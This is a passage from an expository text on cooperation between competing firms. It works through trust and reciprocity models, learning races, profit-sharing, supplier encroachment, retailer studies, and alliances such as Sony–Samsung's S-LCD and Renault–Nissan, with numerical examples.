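In these strategies, cooperation is either on or off. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) instead models a firm's trust in its partner as a number that moves gradually between 0 and 1. A second number, also between 0 and 1, measures the damage past breaches have done to the partner's reputation.

Each period, the firm compares the partner's contribution with an expected baseline. The hyperbolic tangent function turns the difference into a signal between −1 and 1, so one unit above the baseline gives 0.76 and one unit below gives −0.76. With Pant and Yu's typical values, the update rules are:

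- **After a good signal**, trust rises by 0.1 × signal × (1 − trust) × (1 − damage).
- **After a bad signal**, trust falls by 0.3 × size of signal × trust × (1 + 0.5 × *D*), where *D* is the dependence coefficient.
- **Damage** rises after a bad signal by 0.6 × size of signal × (1 − damage). It also fades by 3% of its existing level each period.

Suppose trust starts at 0.8, *D* is 0.6, and the partner falls one unit short once. From then on it contributes one unit more than expected in every period. The rules give this path:

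| | Trust | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | 0.80 | 0 |
| Just after it | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| After 5 good periods | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| After 10 good periods | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| After 16 good periods | 0.80 | 0.28 |

One bad period takes sixteen good ones to repair. Without the reputation damage, it would take ten.

Under the rules Pant and Yu published, the damage from a breach slows the recovery of trust but doesn't cap it, although they describe the damage as a ceiling. Trust keeps rising towards 1 as long as the partner does more than expected. In their simulations, trust after 35 periods of good conduct reached a median of 111% of its level before the breach, and they define anything above 100% as complete recovery.

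The paper also reports, as an emergent property of the model, that the ratio of the two learning rates had a median of 3 across 78,125 combinations of settings. But both learning rates are inputs, so the median of their ratio can be calculated from the values chosen for testing, without running the model.

The actual asymmetry is often much larger than 3 because trust that is already high can fall much further than it can rise. At the starting point in the table, a bad period removes nearly sixteen times as much trust as an equally good period adds.

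Two further consequences of the rules seem wrong for business partners. A partner that delivers exactly what it promised sends a signal of zero, so it never regains any trust. And because the signal levels off, a single shortfall of 2 lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.50, while two shortfalls of 1 lower it to 0.40. A firm planning to cheat by a given amount would therefore lose less trust by doing it all at once.

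Trust affects behaviour through an extra term in each firm's objective: 0.2 × trust × (partner's contribution − baseline) × own contribution. If the partner contributes 2 more than the baseline, each unit the firm contributes is worth an extra 0.32 at a trust of 0.8, but only 0.22 just after the breach. If the partner contributes 2 less, each unit is worth less by the same amounts, so the firm reacts less to a second breach than to the first. Cooperation in the repeated game requires the opposite, because it depends on a threat that stays strong.

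Pant and Yu's April 2026 report on reciprocity, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, adds memory to the model. A firm averages its partner's contributions over the last *k* periods, subtracts the baseline and passes the difference through the same levelling function. It then multiplies the result by its trust and by ρ₀ × *D*^η, where ρ₀ sets the basic strength of the response, *D* measures dependence and η sets how much that dependence matters.

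A firm with a longer memory reacts more mildly to a shortfall, but for more periods. Suppose a partner falls 2 short of the baseline in one period and meets it in all the others. A firm that remembers one period reacts once, with a strength of 0.96 before those multipliers. A firm that remembers four periods sees an average shortfall of 0.5 and reacts with a strength of 0.46 in each of the next four periods, so its total reaction is nearly twice as large.

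The link between dependence and punishment is less convincing. When η is 1, a firm with a *D* of 0.8 punishes four times as strongly as a firm with a *D* of 0.2. But the firm that most needs its partner also loses most by withdrawing cooperation. If Samsung had sent Sony fewer panels than it promised, Sony could hardly have retaliated by refusing the rest.

Some classical game theory already allows for limited memory or imperfect observation. Tit for tat needs a memory of only one period, and Green and Porter's cartel members can't observe each other's output. The reciprocity report overgeneralizes when it justifies limited memory by arguing that classical game theory assumes perfect observation and unlimited recall. The two reciprocity models do add a description of partial responses and slow repair, which an on-off strategy leaves out. They don't explain why a profit-seeking firm would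 respond this way, because they include the wish to reciprocate in its objective.

Pant and Yu score the trust model 49 out of 60 for how well it matches the history of the Renault–Nissan alliance, and the reciprocity model 43 out of 51 for Apple's App Store. The trust model has seven adjustable parameters besides its starting values and baselines, so matching the history of one alliance is weak evidence for it.

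### Learning races

So far, *T*, *R* and *P* have stayed the same from one period to the next. These payoffs change when alliance partners teach each other. If what A learns from B raises its outside option from 3 to 5, the minimum δ for A to keep cooperating rises from 0.4 to 0.67. Once the outside option passes 6, A does better by leaving, however patient it is.

Hamel's *Competition for competence and interpartner learning* (1991) helped establish the view of alliances as learning races, in which each partner tries to absorb the other's skills while protecting its own. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* describes the problem this creates. A good partner risks being exploited, but if all partners exploit each other, the alliance produces less knowledge to share.

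Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, distinguished private from common benefits. *The Scope of Alliances* defines common benefits as those that go to all the participants together, and private benefits as those that go to only some of them. Khanna and his co-authors argued that competition within an alliance is most severe when a firm's private benefits are high relative to its common benefits. A firm with many businesses outside the alliance has more places to use what it learns.

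Suppose firms A and B form a two-year alliance. In the first year, they teach each other and earn 4 each, the same as they would alone. In the second, they sell a joint product and earn 6 each. But A learns faster. By the end of the first year, it could leave and earn 9 from its own version of the product, which would cut B's second-year profit to 1.

A leaves because it can earn 9 outside the partnership, compared with 6 from the joint product. The two firms then earn a total of 10 in the second year instead of 12. If B foresees this, it refuses to teach A, because it would earn 4 + 1 = 5 over the two years by cooperating and 8 by working alone. Each firm then earns 8 instead of the 10 it would have earned had they cooperated in both years, so A's ability to learn leaves it 2 worse off.

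B could pay A to stay. If they split the 2 that staying saves, A gets 10 in the second year and B gets 2. B's total is then 6, still less than 8. A's ability to leave deters B even if A never leaves, because it gives A most of the profit.

The example assumes that A must leave the alliance to use its new skills, but many private benefits don't require a firm to leave. Kapmeier (2005), in *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances*, describes private benefits as skills that a firm applies in fields unrelated to the alliance, which it could do while remaining a loyal partner. Such a firm may lose interest in the alliance once it has learned enough, but it doesn't need to break it up.

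Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, criticized Khanna and colleagues' framework for relying on simple economic models somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. He later asked why a firm would enter a learning race it expected to lose.

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, built that question into a model. Firms F and A can each pay *I*/2 to share knowledge. If both do, a joint project is worth *V*, but F could instead walk away with an outside option of *o*_F and A with *o*_A. They bargain, and each gets its outside option plus half of what remains. Firm A's payoff is therefore

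*o*_A + (*V* − *o*_F − *o*_A)/2 − *I*/2.

The payoff without sharing is zero, so both firms will share only if this expression and the matching one for F are at least zero. That requires *V* − *I* to be at least as large as the gap between *o*_F and *o*_A. If both firms learn the same amount, however large, the gap is zero and *V* only has to be at least as large as *I*.

Suppose *V* is 20, *I* is 4, and A learns nothing it can use alone. If F's outside option is 18, A would end up with −1, so it refuses. Both firms then get nothing from a project with a net value of 16. If F could commit to learning less, so that its outside option was 12, A would get 2 and F would get 14. F would do best with an outside option of 16, the highest that leaves A willing to share.

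A strong firm therefore benefits from learning quickly only up to a point, and beyond that it gains by holding itself back. This may explain why few firms in the studies that Arora and colleagues cite seem to have raced.

### How partners split the profit

Even firms that trust each other may contribute too little if they share the return equally, as in the joint laboratory of the previous section. If every dollar invested returns $1.50 and the firms share the return in proportion to their investments, each gets back the full $1.50 on every dollar it puts in, so both invest all they can. But to share the return this way, the partners must be able to measure what each has invested.

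In *Collaborating to Compete*, Amaldoss, Meyer and colleagues (2000) tested two profit-sharing rules in a laboratory experiment. Two alliances competed for a market, and each participant decided how much to commit to their own alliance. The winning alliance split the profit either equally or in proportion to what each partner had committed.

The effect of the rule depended on the size of the prize and the kind of alliance. When partners contributed the same kind of work to one product and the prize was large, the rule made no difference, because beating the other alliance was worth enough that partners invested either way. Partners who developed separate versions in parallel committed less, which makes sense if the alliance uses only the better version and the money spent on the other is wasted.

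*Cross-Function and Same-Function Alliances* compares alliances whose partners contribute different kinds of work with those whose partners contribute the same kind. In theory, cross-function alliances have two equilibria: a worse one in which each partner holds back because it expects the others to, and a better one in which partners may invest more than they would in a same-function alliance. The analysis also predicts that adding partners reduces effort in same-function alliances but not in cross-function ones. Experiments that varied the alliance type and the number of partners supported these predictions.

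The free-riding problem in the joint laboratory therefore applies best to firms that contribute the same thing. When each firm supplies a different essential part, the problem is more like the coordination game in the first section. The organizers enforced the split in both experiments, so the results don't show whether rivals could keep to a split without enforcement.

### What safeguards change

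Firms can also change the payoffs before they start cooperating. Each common safeguard changes a different part of the condition δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), and each has a drawback.

**Staged investment** makes future profits larger relative to the present gain from cheating. If the firms run the know-how project at half size for one period and at full size afterwards, a firm that cheats in the first period gains only 1 but loses 3 in every later one. A δ of 0.25 is then enough for the first period, though the firms still need 0.4 once the project reaches full size. Keeping the project at half size throughout would leave the threshold at 0.4, because *T*, *R* and *P* would all be halved. The trial period costs each firm 3 in delayed profit. If the stages have a known end, the last one is still exposed to cheating, so partners should avoid saving the most valuable know-how for it.

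**Limits on disclosure** lower *T* because a firm that cheats has less to take, but they often lower *R* too. If a limit reduces *T* from 8 to 7 and leaves *R* at 6, the threshold falls to 0.25. If *R* also falls to 5, the threshold rises to 0.5. In this example, the limit makes cooperation easier to sustain only if *R* stays above 5.4.

Nypro, a maker of moulded plastics, worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. Arora and colleagues describe how Nypro's senior managers resisted merging the two engineering teams more fully. Much of Nypro's technology consisted of trade secrets, which Vistakon could have used to develop alternatives or to bargain down Nypro's prices. SEMATECH, a consortium of semiconductor makers, gave up developing a complete manufacturing process of its own because its members didn't want to reveal theirs to each other.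 It concentrated on spreading technology instead.

The firm that receives the knowledge can also limit who inside the firm sees it. Toyota keeps the consultants who help its suppliers separate from its purchasing department, so that suppliers can reveal a saving without facing a demand for lower prices. Intel set up a laboratory with no products and no profit target to work with makers of complementary products. The laboratory's head insisted that the separation be visible to outsiders, because partners can't rely on it if they can't observe it. The drawback is that the firm's own product teams learn less, or learn it later.

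A strong firm can also reassure partners by working with two whose knowledge overlaps. In the earlier example, F's outside option was 18 and A refused to share. Suppose F adds a second partner just like A, and what it learns from the two overlaps so much that leaving both would bring it 27 instead of 36. Arora and colleagues divide the profit by the Shapley value, which gives each partner 0.5 after its costs, so both now share. Overlap has the opposite effect if one partner could help F finish the other's abandoned project, because F can then drop either of them more easily.

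**Joint ownership** can reduce *T* because a firm that cheats bears part of the harm it causes. If each firm owned 20% of the other's profit, a firm that withheld alone would get 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 instead of 8, and the threshold would fall to 0.17. With stakes above about 29%, each firm would do better to share even in a single period. However, such stakes also soften competition for customers (see the section on shared research).

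A joint venture that owns the new patents lowers *P* instead, because a firm that leaves can't take them with it. Lowering *P* from 3 to 2 reduces the threshold to 0.33. But this ownership arrangement also leaves both firms worse off if the venture fails even though neither cheated.

Partners can also promise the weaker firm a larger share of the surplus they bargain over. In Arora and colleagues' model with a *V* of 20, the weaker firm, A, then refuses only if F's outside option exceeds 18, instead of 16. Above 18, even the whole surplus is too small to cover A's costs. The promise must also hold when F wants to renegotiate it.

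**Exit terms** make betrayal more expensive. If a firm that withholds must pay a fee of 2 in the next period, the threshold in the know-how game falls from 0.4 to about 0.31. But this requires a court that can establish who was at fault. When it can't, the fee fails to encourage sharing in the model by Arora and colleagues. Suppose F, with its outside option of 18, promises to pay A a fee of 3 if the alliance ends early. If A shares its knowledge, the fee strengthens A's bargaining position and A ends up with 2. If A shares nothing and lets the alliance collapse, it collects 3. A larger fee raises both payoffs equally, so A always does better by 1 if it doesn't share.

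Heavy penalties for leaving also trap firms in projects that have gone wrong. Suppose *V* is 10 for certain, *I* is 5, F's outside option is 6 and A's is zero. A would lose 0.5 by sharing, so it refuses. If *V* is instead equally likely to be 2 or 18, A expects to gain 0.5, because the firms can separate if the project turns out badly and divide a much larger surplus if it turns out well. A heavy penalty for leaving would reduce that benefit and give A less reason to join.

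## Buying from a rival and selling to one

Rivals also cooperate through ordinary trade, when one sells the other a component or a finished product to resell. The seller then earns money on its rival's sales. Suppose a phone maker earns 30 on each of its own phones and 20 on each screen it sells to a competitor. Winning a customer from that competitor then adds only 10 to its earnings, rather than 30, because it gains a phone sale but loses a screen sale. It therefore has less reason to undercut the competitor. Refusing to sell the screens would cost it 20 for each phone the competitor sells, and would hardly hurt the competitor if another firm made screens nearly as good.

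The buyer has its own reasons to accept. The next-best screen might cost it 6 more per phone, and buying from its rival gives that rival a reason to compete less hard. But the rival could spend its 20 on making better phones.

In *Competing with the Gloves On*, Arya and Mittendorf apply this reasoning to suppliers that sell both through retailers and directly to consumers. They advise such a supplier not to retaliate when a retailer runs advertisements against its website, as long as the retailer doesn't attack the brand. Suppose the advertisements move ten customers from the website, where the supplier earns 15 on each, to the retailer, where it earns 10 on each. The supplier loses 50, whereas losing those customers to an unrelated competitor would cost it 150.

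### Two markups in one chain

A supplier and a retailer can both lose from the way they set prices, even if they don't compete with each other. In double marginalization, two firms in a supply chain each add a markup, and the final price ends up higher than the one that would maximize their combined profit.

Suppose the retail price is 100 minus the quantity sold, and neither production nor retailing costs anything. A single owner would sell 50 units at 50 and earn 2,500. With separate firms, the retailer buys (100 − *w*)/2 units at a wholesale price of *w*, and the supplier does best by setting *w* at 50. The retailer then buys 25 units and sells them at 75. The supplier earns 1,250 and the retailer 625, for a total of 1,875, which is 625 less than a single owner would earn. The total is lower because each firm ignores the profit the other loses when its markup reduces sales.

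### A supplier that opens its own channel

Economists use the word "encroachment" for a supplier's decision to sell directly to its retailers' customers. Arya, Mittendorf and Sappington (2007), in *The Bright Side of Supplier Encroachment*, showed that a retailer can gain from it, even if the new channel offers the same product to the same customers. Li (2015), in *Disintermediation and Co-opetition in Platform Ecosystems and Modern Value Chains*, sets out the steps of their model:

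1. The supplier sets the wholesale price *w*.
2. The retailer orders *q*ᵣ units.
3. The supplier sees the order and sells *q*ₛ units directly, at a selling cost of *c* each.
4. The retail price is *a* − *q*ᵣ − *q*ₛ.

We solve the model backwards. In step 3, the supplier's best choice is *q*ₛ = (*a* − *c* − *q*ᵣ)/2, so each extra unit the retailer orders replaces half a unit of direct sales. The retailer takes this into account and orders (*a* + *c*)/2 − *w*. The supplier's total profit, *w* × *q*ᵣ + *q*ₛ², is then highest when

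*w* = (3*a* − *c*)/6.

At that price the retailer orders 2*c*/3 units and earns *c*/3 on each, or 2*c*²/9 altogether. The supplier earns (3*a*² − 6*ac* + 7*c*²)/12. With *a* = 100 and *c* = 56, the results are:

| | No direct channel | Direct channel |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | 50 | 40.7 |
| Retailer's order | 25 | 37.3 |
| Direct sales | 0 | 3.3 |
| Retail price | 75 | 59.3 |
| Retailer's profit | 625 | 697 |
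| Supplier's profit | 1,250 | 1,529 |

Direct sales bring in only 11 of the supplier's 1,529. Nearly all of its gain comes from selling more to the retailer. When the supplier has its own channel, an extra unit from the retailer lowers the retail price by only half as much as it would without one, because it replaces some direct sales. A cut of 1 in the wholesale price therefore raises the retailer's order by one unit instead of half a unit, which makes it worthwhile for the supplier to charge less.

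The supplier sells directly only if *c* is below 0.6*a*, and throughout that range it earns more than it would without the direct channel. The retailer gains only if 2*c*²/9 is greater than *a*²/16, which means *c* must be above about 0.53*a*. So when the supplier sells directly, both firms gain only if *c* is between about 0.53*a* and 0.6*a*. If *c* were 30 in the example, the retailer's profit would fall from 625 to 200.

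A direct channel can matter even when the supplier doesn't use it. If *c* is somewhat above 0.6*a*, the retailer orders just enough to make direct sales unprofitable. With *c* at 62, it buys 38 units at 43 and earns 722. With *c* at 70, it buys 30 units at 55 and earns 450. The retailer stops gaining from the channel once *c* passes about 0.65*a*.

The supplier could also avoid the double markup by charging a fixed fee instead of opening a direct channel. If it supplied the product at cost for a fee of 1,800, the retailer would sell 50 units at 50 and keep 700. Both firms would earn more than with the direct channel. Li, Gilbert and Lai (2015), in *Supplier Encroachment as an Enhancement or a Hindrance to Nonlinear Pricing*, note that when both firms know the market equally well, encroachment loses its advantage if the supplier can price this way. The 2007 result therefore applies to firms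 that trade at a simple price per unit.

### Who moves first, and who knows the market

The shared gain also depends on the retailer ordering first. If the two firms choose their quantities at the same time, the retailer can't use a large order to push back direct sales. Solving the other versions of the game with *c* at 56 gives:

| | Wholesale price | Direct sales | Retailer's profit | Supplier's profit |
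|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct channel | 50 | 0 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Retailer orders first | 40.7 | 3.3 | 697 | 1,529 |
| Both choose at once | 44.4 | 10.8 | 502 | 1,111 |
| Supplier commits first | 50 | 0 | 625 | 1,250 |

When both firms choose their quantities at the same time, the channel makes both worse off, and no other value of *c* would make both better off. The supplier would do better to promise credibly never to open one. Li defends the assumption that the retailer orders first by arguing that a supplier can't commit to keeping its quantity fixed after it sees the order. In *Endogenous Timing in Vertically-Related Markets*, Din and Sun (2018) let an integrated firm and its downstream competitor choose when to move, and found that they move in sequence when they compete in quantities.

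Private information can also turn a shared gain into a shared loss. In Li's version, only the retailer knows how large the market is. Suppose *a* is 100 with 90% probability and 135 otherwise, and *c* is still 56. At a wholesale price of 40.7, a retailer in the large market would earn about 1,503 by ordering 54.8 units, the amount that suits a market of that size. It would earn about 2,003 by ordering only 37.3 units, because the supplier would think the market was small and make fewer direct sales.

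A retailer whose market really is small therefore has to order much less, about 25 units, to prove it. Because a low wholesale price will no longer bring in such large orders, the supplier raises the price to about 48.3. On average the retailer earns 470 and the supplier 1,267, compared with 697 and 1,339 without the channel. If the supplier could see the size of the market, the averages would be 697 and 1,637. Li finds that encroachment can therefore make a retailer willing to share its sales information, provided it can prove the information is true.

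The wholesale price can also rise when the two firms supply each other. *Supplier Encroachment with Mutual Outsourcing* (2023) studies a supplier that enters its customer's market and then buys a different input from that customer. It finds that the customer may pay more for the input it buys and that consumers may be worse off, although the customer can still gain overall.

### What retailers did when suppliers opened webshops

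The largest study of actual retailers contradicts the model's main prediction about prices. *How Do Retailers Change Their Strategy When Suppliers Like Sony Start Direct* (Van Crombrugge, Breugelmans and colleagues, 2024) followed nearly 2,000 retailers after a toy supplier opened a webshop. In the next six months, the average retailer ordered 15 fewer distinct products (a fall of 18.75%) and paid a wholesale price €0.79 (20.84%) higher, while the total value of its orders fell by 11.69%. Erasmus School of Economics' *When brands sell direct, how do retail partners respond?* puts the supplier's lost orders at about €785,000 across the UK and France.

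In the 2007 model, the wholesale price falls whenever the supplier sells directly. Part of the rise in the toy study may come from retailers buying a different mix of products or losing discounts on smaller orders. But the retailers could also fill their shelves with other brands, an option the model leaves out.

That option can make encroachment unprofitable. In the earlier example with *c* at 30, the retailer earns 200. If it could earn 300 by giving the same shelf to another brand, it would drop the supplier. The supplier would then earn 1,225 from direct sales alone, less than the 1,250 it earned before it opened the direct channel. To keep the retailer, it would have to offer better terms.

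The largest toy retailers didn't reduce the value of their orders. Van Crombrugge and colleagues attribute this partly to powerful retailers' confidence that the supplier would keep supporting them. The results fit the models of bargaining better than the models of trust, because relationship quality had much less effect than the researchers expected, softening a retailer's response only when the relationship was particularly strong.

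A second study looked at what happened in the shops. Van Crombrugge, Breugelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Retailer marketing mix response when launching a direct channel*, examined a consumer electronics maker that opened its own site in early 2009. According to MediaCat's *Retailers withdraw when brands go DTC*, the data covered 19 retailers for a year before and a year after the launch:

| | Products stocked | Sales of the brand |
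|---|---|---|
| All retailers | −4.27% | −14.7% |
| Small independent electronics shops | −14.03% | −35.84% |
| Electronics chains | +1.87% | +6.05% |

The small shops also raised their prices for the brand by 4.82%. The chains' results are closer to the idea of a larger total, since the site may have made the brand better known and the chains could benefit through their own websites. However, the site launched just after the 2008 financial crisis, so small shops may have had other reasons to cut back.

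Retailers may also benefit once a direct channel is established. *Does the online direct channel cannibalize or synergize the retail Network?* (Van Crombrugge, Holtrop and colleagues, 2025) used sales data from a toy maker and found that retailers' sales tended to rise when the maker cut prices in its own online shop, though results varied widely between retailers. If the shop were only taking customers from retailers, retailers' sales should have fallen. The two toy studies are compatible because the first measured how retailers reacted to the launch, while the second measured how customers reacted to later prices.

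Suppliers can try to reassure their retailers by limiting their own direct sales. Arya and Mittendorf describe how Mattel promised that its online toy shops would make up less than 1% of the sales of the brands involved. Mattel also set higher prices online and kept some popular toys off the site. In the model, such limits make direct sales less of a threat to retailers, but they also give the supplier less reason to lower its wholesale price.

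### Investing before the price is settled

The hold-up problem, discussed earlier with biform games, is worse when the partners are competitors, because a rival may win customers while it delays the talks. Suppose a phone maker must spend 10 to redesign its phone around a rival's screen, and the new design would create 16 of value. If the two firms would split the 16 equally afterwards, the phone maker would get back only 8, so it doesn't invest, and the firms miss a net gain of 6.

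A long contract can solve the problem by fixing the split before anyone invests. If the firms agree that the rival will get 3 of the 16, the phone maker keeps 13 and both come out 3 ahead. But a contract that fixes the price may still leave the rival free to deliver late or to keep its best screens for its own phones.

Hannah and Eisenhardt (2016), in *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks*, used a biform game to study firms that tailor their products to each other, such as the fitness-device maker Garmin and the online network Strava, which designed features to work closely together. In the model, weaker firms are the most willing to tailor their products, since they would capture little value otherwise. Stronger firms have more to lose and are likely to take part only if a contract can set in advance how the value will be divided.

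A second source, meaning another supplier of the same part, gives the buyer a better outside option. Suppose the phone maker could use another firm's screen and still create 13. It is then sure of 13, and gets half of the remaining 3 if it buys from its rival, for a total of 14.5. The redesign now earns it 4.5, so it would be worth paying up to 4.5 to get the second supplier ready. (The supplier in the branded-ingredient game did the same thing from the other side, by paying to create a more credible alternative customer.)

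Second sourcing protects the buyer's investment but reduces the return on the supplier's. If the screen maker, rather than the buyer, had to spend 10 on a production line for this phone, it would get back only 1.5 and wouldn't build the line. The buyer may then have to guarantee a minimum order. A supplier that competes with its buyers may also try to keep a second source out of the market. Chen and Riordan (2003), in *Vertical Integration, Exclusive Dealing, and Ex Post Cartelization*, show that an integrated firm can use exclusive contracts to shut out an equally efficient supplier.

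Shared ownership works without a detailed contract or a second supplier. If the phone maker owned 25% of its rival and the split stayed at 8 each, it would get its own 8 plus 2 from its stake, and break even on the redesign. With any larger stake, it would profit. The drawback, as with the ownership stakes discussed earlier, is that the two firms would compete less hard for customers.

### Samsung and Apple

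Samsung and Apple kept trading with each other through seven years of lawsuits. Samsung made the processors for the early iPhones while selling phones of its own. In April 2011 Apple sued Samsung for copying the iPhone and iPad, and Samsung sued back. A California jury awarded Apple about $1.05 billion in August 2012. After several appeals and retrials, another jury set the damages at $539 million in May 2018, and the companies settled the following month.

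Meanwhile, Apple found a second source for its processors. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, became the main producer of the iPhone's processor in 2014. Samsung and TSMC both made the 2015 processor, and TSMC alone made the 2016 one. The change gave Apple a supplier with no phone business of its own to favour, but it also left Apple dependent on one company again.

Apple took longer to find alternatives for screens. Samsung was the only supplier of the organic LED (OLED) screen in the iPhone X of 2017, and Apple later added LG Display and the Chinese firm BOE as suppliers. Apple had agreed to buy a minimum number of screens from Samsung, which protected Samsung's investment in production. Analysts estimated that Apple paid Samsung about $950 million in 2020 for buying fewer than it had promised.

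These events fit the models of hold-up and outside options, since Apple looked for other suppliers and Samsung obtained a guarantee for its investment. They are weaker evidence that supplying a rival makes a firm compete less hard. The prices Apple paid are not public, so we can't tell how much profit from supplying Apple was lost when Samsung won a phone customer from it. Samsung's phone managers may also have had little reason to care about the profits of its screen business.

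### Competing with the owner of the store

App developers face a similar problem when the owner of the store they sell through offers a competing app. The store owner supplies access to customers and usually takes a commission. Suppose the store owner and an independent company each run a music service that charges 10 a month and pays 7 of it to record companies. If the store takes a 30% commission from the independent service, that service pays 3 and has nothing left. The store owner earns 3 whichever service the customer chooses, so it gains nothing by taking a subscriber from its rival.

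This changes if a customer subscribes on the rival's own website. The rival then keeps 3 and the store owner gets nothing, so winning that subscriber would be worth 3 to the store owner. The store owner also has a strong reason to stop developers from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere.

Apple's dispute with the music service Spotify was about such a rule. Apple launched Apple Music in 2015, and Spotify complained to the European Commission in 2019. In March 2024, the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for preventing music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper ways to subscribe outside the App Store. Apple said it would appeal.

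Developers have few ways to respond on their own. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* lists the main ones: investing less, delaying updates or looking for another platform. None of these is much of a threat from a small developer that the platform can easily replace, as in Pant and Yu's example. A developer with many loyal customers can do more harm by leaving.

Li reports a study with Ashish Agarwal of how competing photo-sharing apps fared when Facebook connected its own app, Instagram, more closely to its platform. Many more people used Instagram to share photos on Facebook. Small independent apps lost a large part of their demand, while big ones lost much less. Many of Instagram's new users hadn't used any photo-sharing app before, so total use of such apps rose. In the models of added value, a firm can enlarge the total while making its smaller partners worse off, as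 Facebook did, but those partners then have less reason to keep developing.

A store owner's commission can also encourage cooperation, because it gives the owner a share of the money from its rivals' sales. *Games of Supplier Encroachment Channel Selection and E-tailer's Information Sharing* (Tang, Sethi and Wang, 2023) models an online retailer that resells a supplier's product and can also let the supplier sell on its site for a commission. In the model, the wholesale price is lowest when the supplier sells on the retailer's site, higher when the supplier opens its own shop, and highest when it doesn't sell directly.

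The retailer in this model also has better information about demand than the supplier, and shares it only when the commission is moderate. If the commission is very low, the retailer earns too little from the supplier's sales to justify giving up its advantage. If the commission is very high, the supplier doesn't sell on the site, so the retailer has no reason to share.

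## What happened in alliances between rivals

Apple bought screens from Samsung without owning any of the factories. Sony paid for half of the plants in S-LCD, its panel venture with Samsung, but left after less than eight years. Renault and Nissan have been partners since 1999 but have changed the terms of their alliance several times.

### Sony and Samsung build panel plants

When large flat televisions became popular, Sony had no plant of its own to make the LCD or plasma screens they needed, according to Glass on Web's *Sony, Samsung team on flat TV screens*. The Financial Times' *Samsung and Sony unite on flat screens* (2004) reported that Sony was also behind Sharp in flat-screen televisions. Samsung was the biggest maker of LCD panels, but a new plant was expensive and would be profitable only if it ran close to full capacity. Sony could provide half the money and steady demand for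 the panels.

According to the founding announcement, reprinted in Hartware's *Establishment of A Joint Company for Amorphous TFT LCD Product Production* (2004), Samsung received half the shares plus one and Sony received the rest. Samsung chose the chief executive and Sony the chief financial officer. Equipment for the first production line would cost about $2 billion in total, though Pant and Yu treat that figure as Sony's own contribution. The line would process 60,000 sheets of glass a month, each large enough for eight 40-inch screens.

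That line started in April 2005. CDRinfo's *Sony-Samsung Unit to Make Most Advanced LCD Panels* (2006) reported that the partners then agreed to split evenly the $1.9 billion cost of a second line for larger sheets. The second line started in August 2007, and eight months later they signed a contract for a third, according to Widescreen Review's *Samsung And Sony Agree To Establish Additional 8th Generation Line At S-LCD* (2008). These decisions are better evidence that both firms gained than their public statements are, because each could have stopped after the first line.

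Sony and Samsung also limited what they shared. Sony planned to distinguish its televisions through its own signal processing and design, according to *S-LCD Amorphous TFT LCD Manufacturing Building Completed for 7th Generation LCDs Equipment* (2004). In December 2004, the two companies licensed thousands of patents to each other but left out those behind their most distinctive features.

Gnyawali and Park (2011) studied the venture in depth in *Co-opetition between giants*. They concluded that such cooperation is difficult but helps firms address major technological problems, and that it led other firms to form similar partnerships. They also argued that a firm's skill at managing coopetition affects how much it benefits. Although Samsung and Sony owned the venture equally, Samsung became the world's largest television seller in 2006 and kept that position, while Sony's television business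 lost money for years.

### Why Sony sold its stake

In December 2011, a few months after Gnyawali and Park's article appeared, Sony agreed to sell its shares in the venture to Samsung for about 1.08 trillion won ($935 million). That was about 65% of Sony's half of the venture's capital, which was 1.65 trillion won.

By then there were too many panels on the market. Prices had fallen and Sony was buying more from other makers, as NDTV reported at the time. Sony's *Form 20-F* for the year to March 2012 shows television sales falling 30%, from about 1,200 billion yen to 840 billion. Because the S-LCD plants were running well below capacity, Sony had to pay an extra 22.8 billion yen in panel costs.

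Part-owning a plant can save a firm money at first but cost it more than buying elsewhere if prices and demand fall. Suppose a part-owner pays 50 a year towards a plant's running costs, plus 1 for each screen, and can take up to 50 screens a year. If other suppliers charge 3 per screen, 50 screens cost the part-owner 100 instead of 150. If the market price then falls to 1.5 and the firm needs only 40 screens, it pays 90 a year for screens it could buy elsewhere for 60.

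Sony expected a similar saving, which it estimated at about 50 billion yen a year. It would keep buying panels from Samsung, but at market prices and without the cost of running a factory, according to the firms' joint statement, reprinted in TweakTown's *Sony and Samsung Shift to New LCD Panel Business Alliance*. Sony also expected to record a loss of about 66 billion yen on its shares (the final figure was 60 billion), but most of that reflected value the shares had already lost, so the loss was no reason to stay.

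In 2004, the venture met two conditions from the earlier models. The partners' contributions were complementary, and Sony had a poor outside option because it had no large-panel plant of its own. In 2011 the contributions were still complementary, since Samsung made panels and Sony made televisions, but Sony no longer needed to own a factory to get panels. Its outside option had become better than its share of the venture, and a firm in that position will leave a partnership whatever its discount factor.

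There is little sign that either firm cheated. The firms attributed the sale to market conditions and agreed that their engineers would keep working together. Their cooperation continued as ordinary trade between rivals.

Sony had also taken a 7% stake in a panel venture with Sharp in December 2009, so it had the second source that Pant and Yu treat as hypothetical. We can't tell how much this contributed to the exit, because panel prices were falling at about the same time.

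### Renault rescues Nissan

In 1999, Nissan had more than 2 trillion yen of debt and few possible rescuers. Renault paid about $5 billion for 36.8% of the company and sent one of its executives, Carlos Ghosn, to run the recovery. Ghosn closed five plants, cut 21,000 jobs and returned Nissan to profit within two years. Renault was strong in Europe but weak in North America and Asia, where Nissan had factories and dealers. The partners later shared purchasing, engines and the basic structures of their cars. Mitsubishi joined them in 2016, and the three companies estimated their benefit from the alliance at €5.7 billion for 2017.

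In 2002, Renault raised its stake in Nissan to 44.4%, and Nissan bought 15% of Renault without voting rights. By 2017, Nissan was selling 5.8 million vehicles a year and Renault 3.8 million. Nissan also accounted for about €2.8 billion of Renault's €5.2 billion net profit, but only Renault had voting rights in the other company.

The core explains why this was hard to sustain. Suppose the alliance creates 12 a year, and Nissan accepts 4 because it could earn only 1 alone. If Nissan recovers enough to earn 6 alone, a share of 4 is no longer in the core. Nissan would normally ask for more or leave, but a partner that owns more than 40% of its shares can make both difficult.

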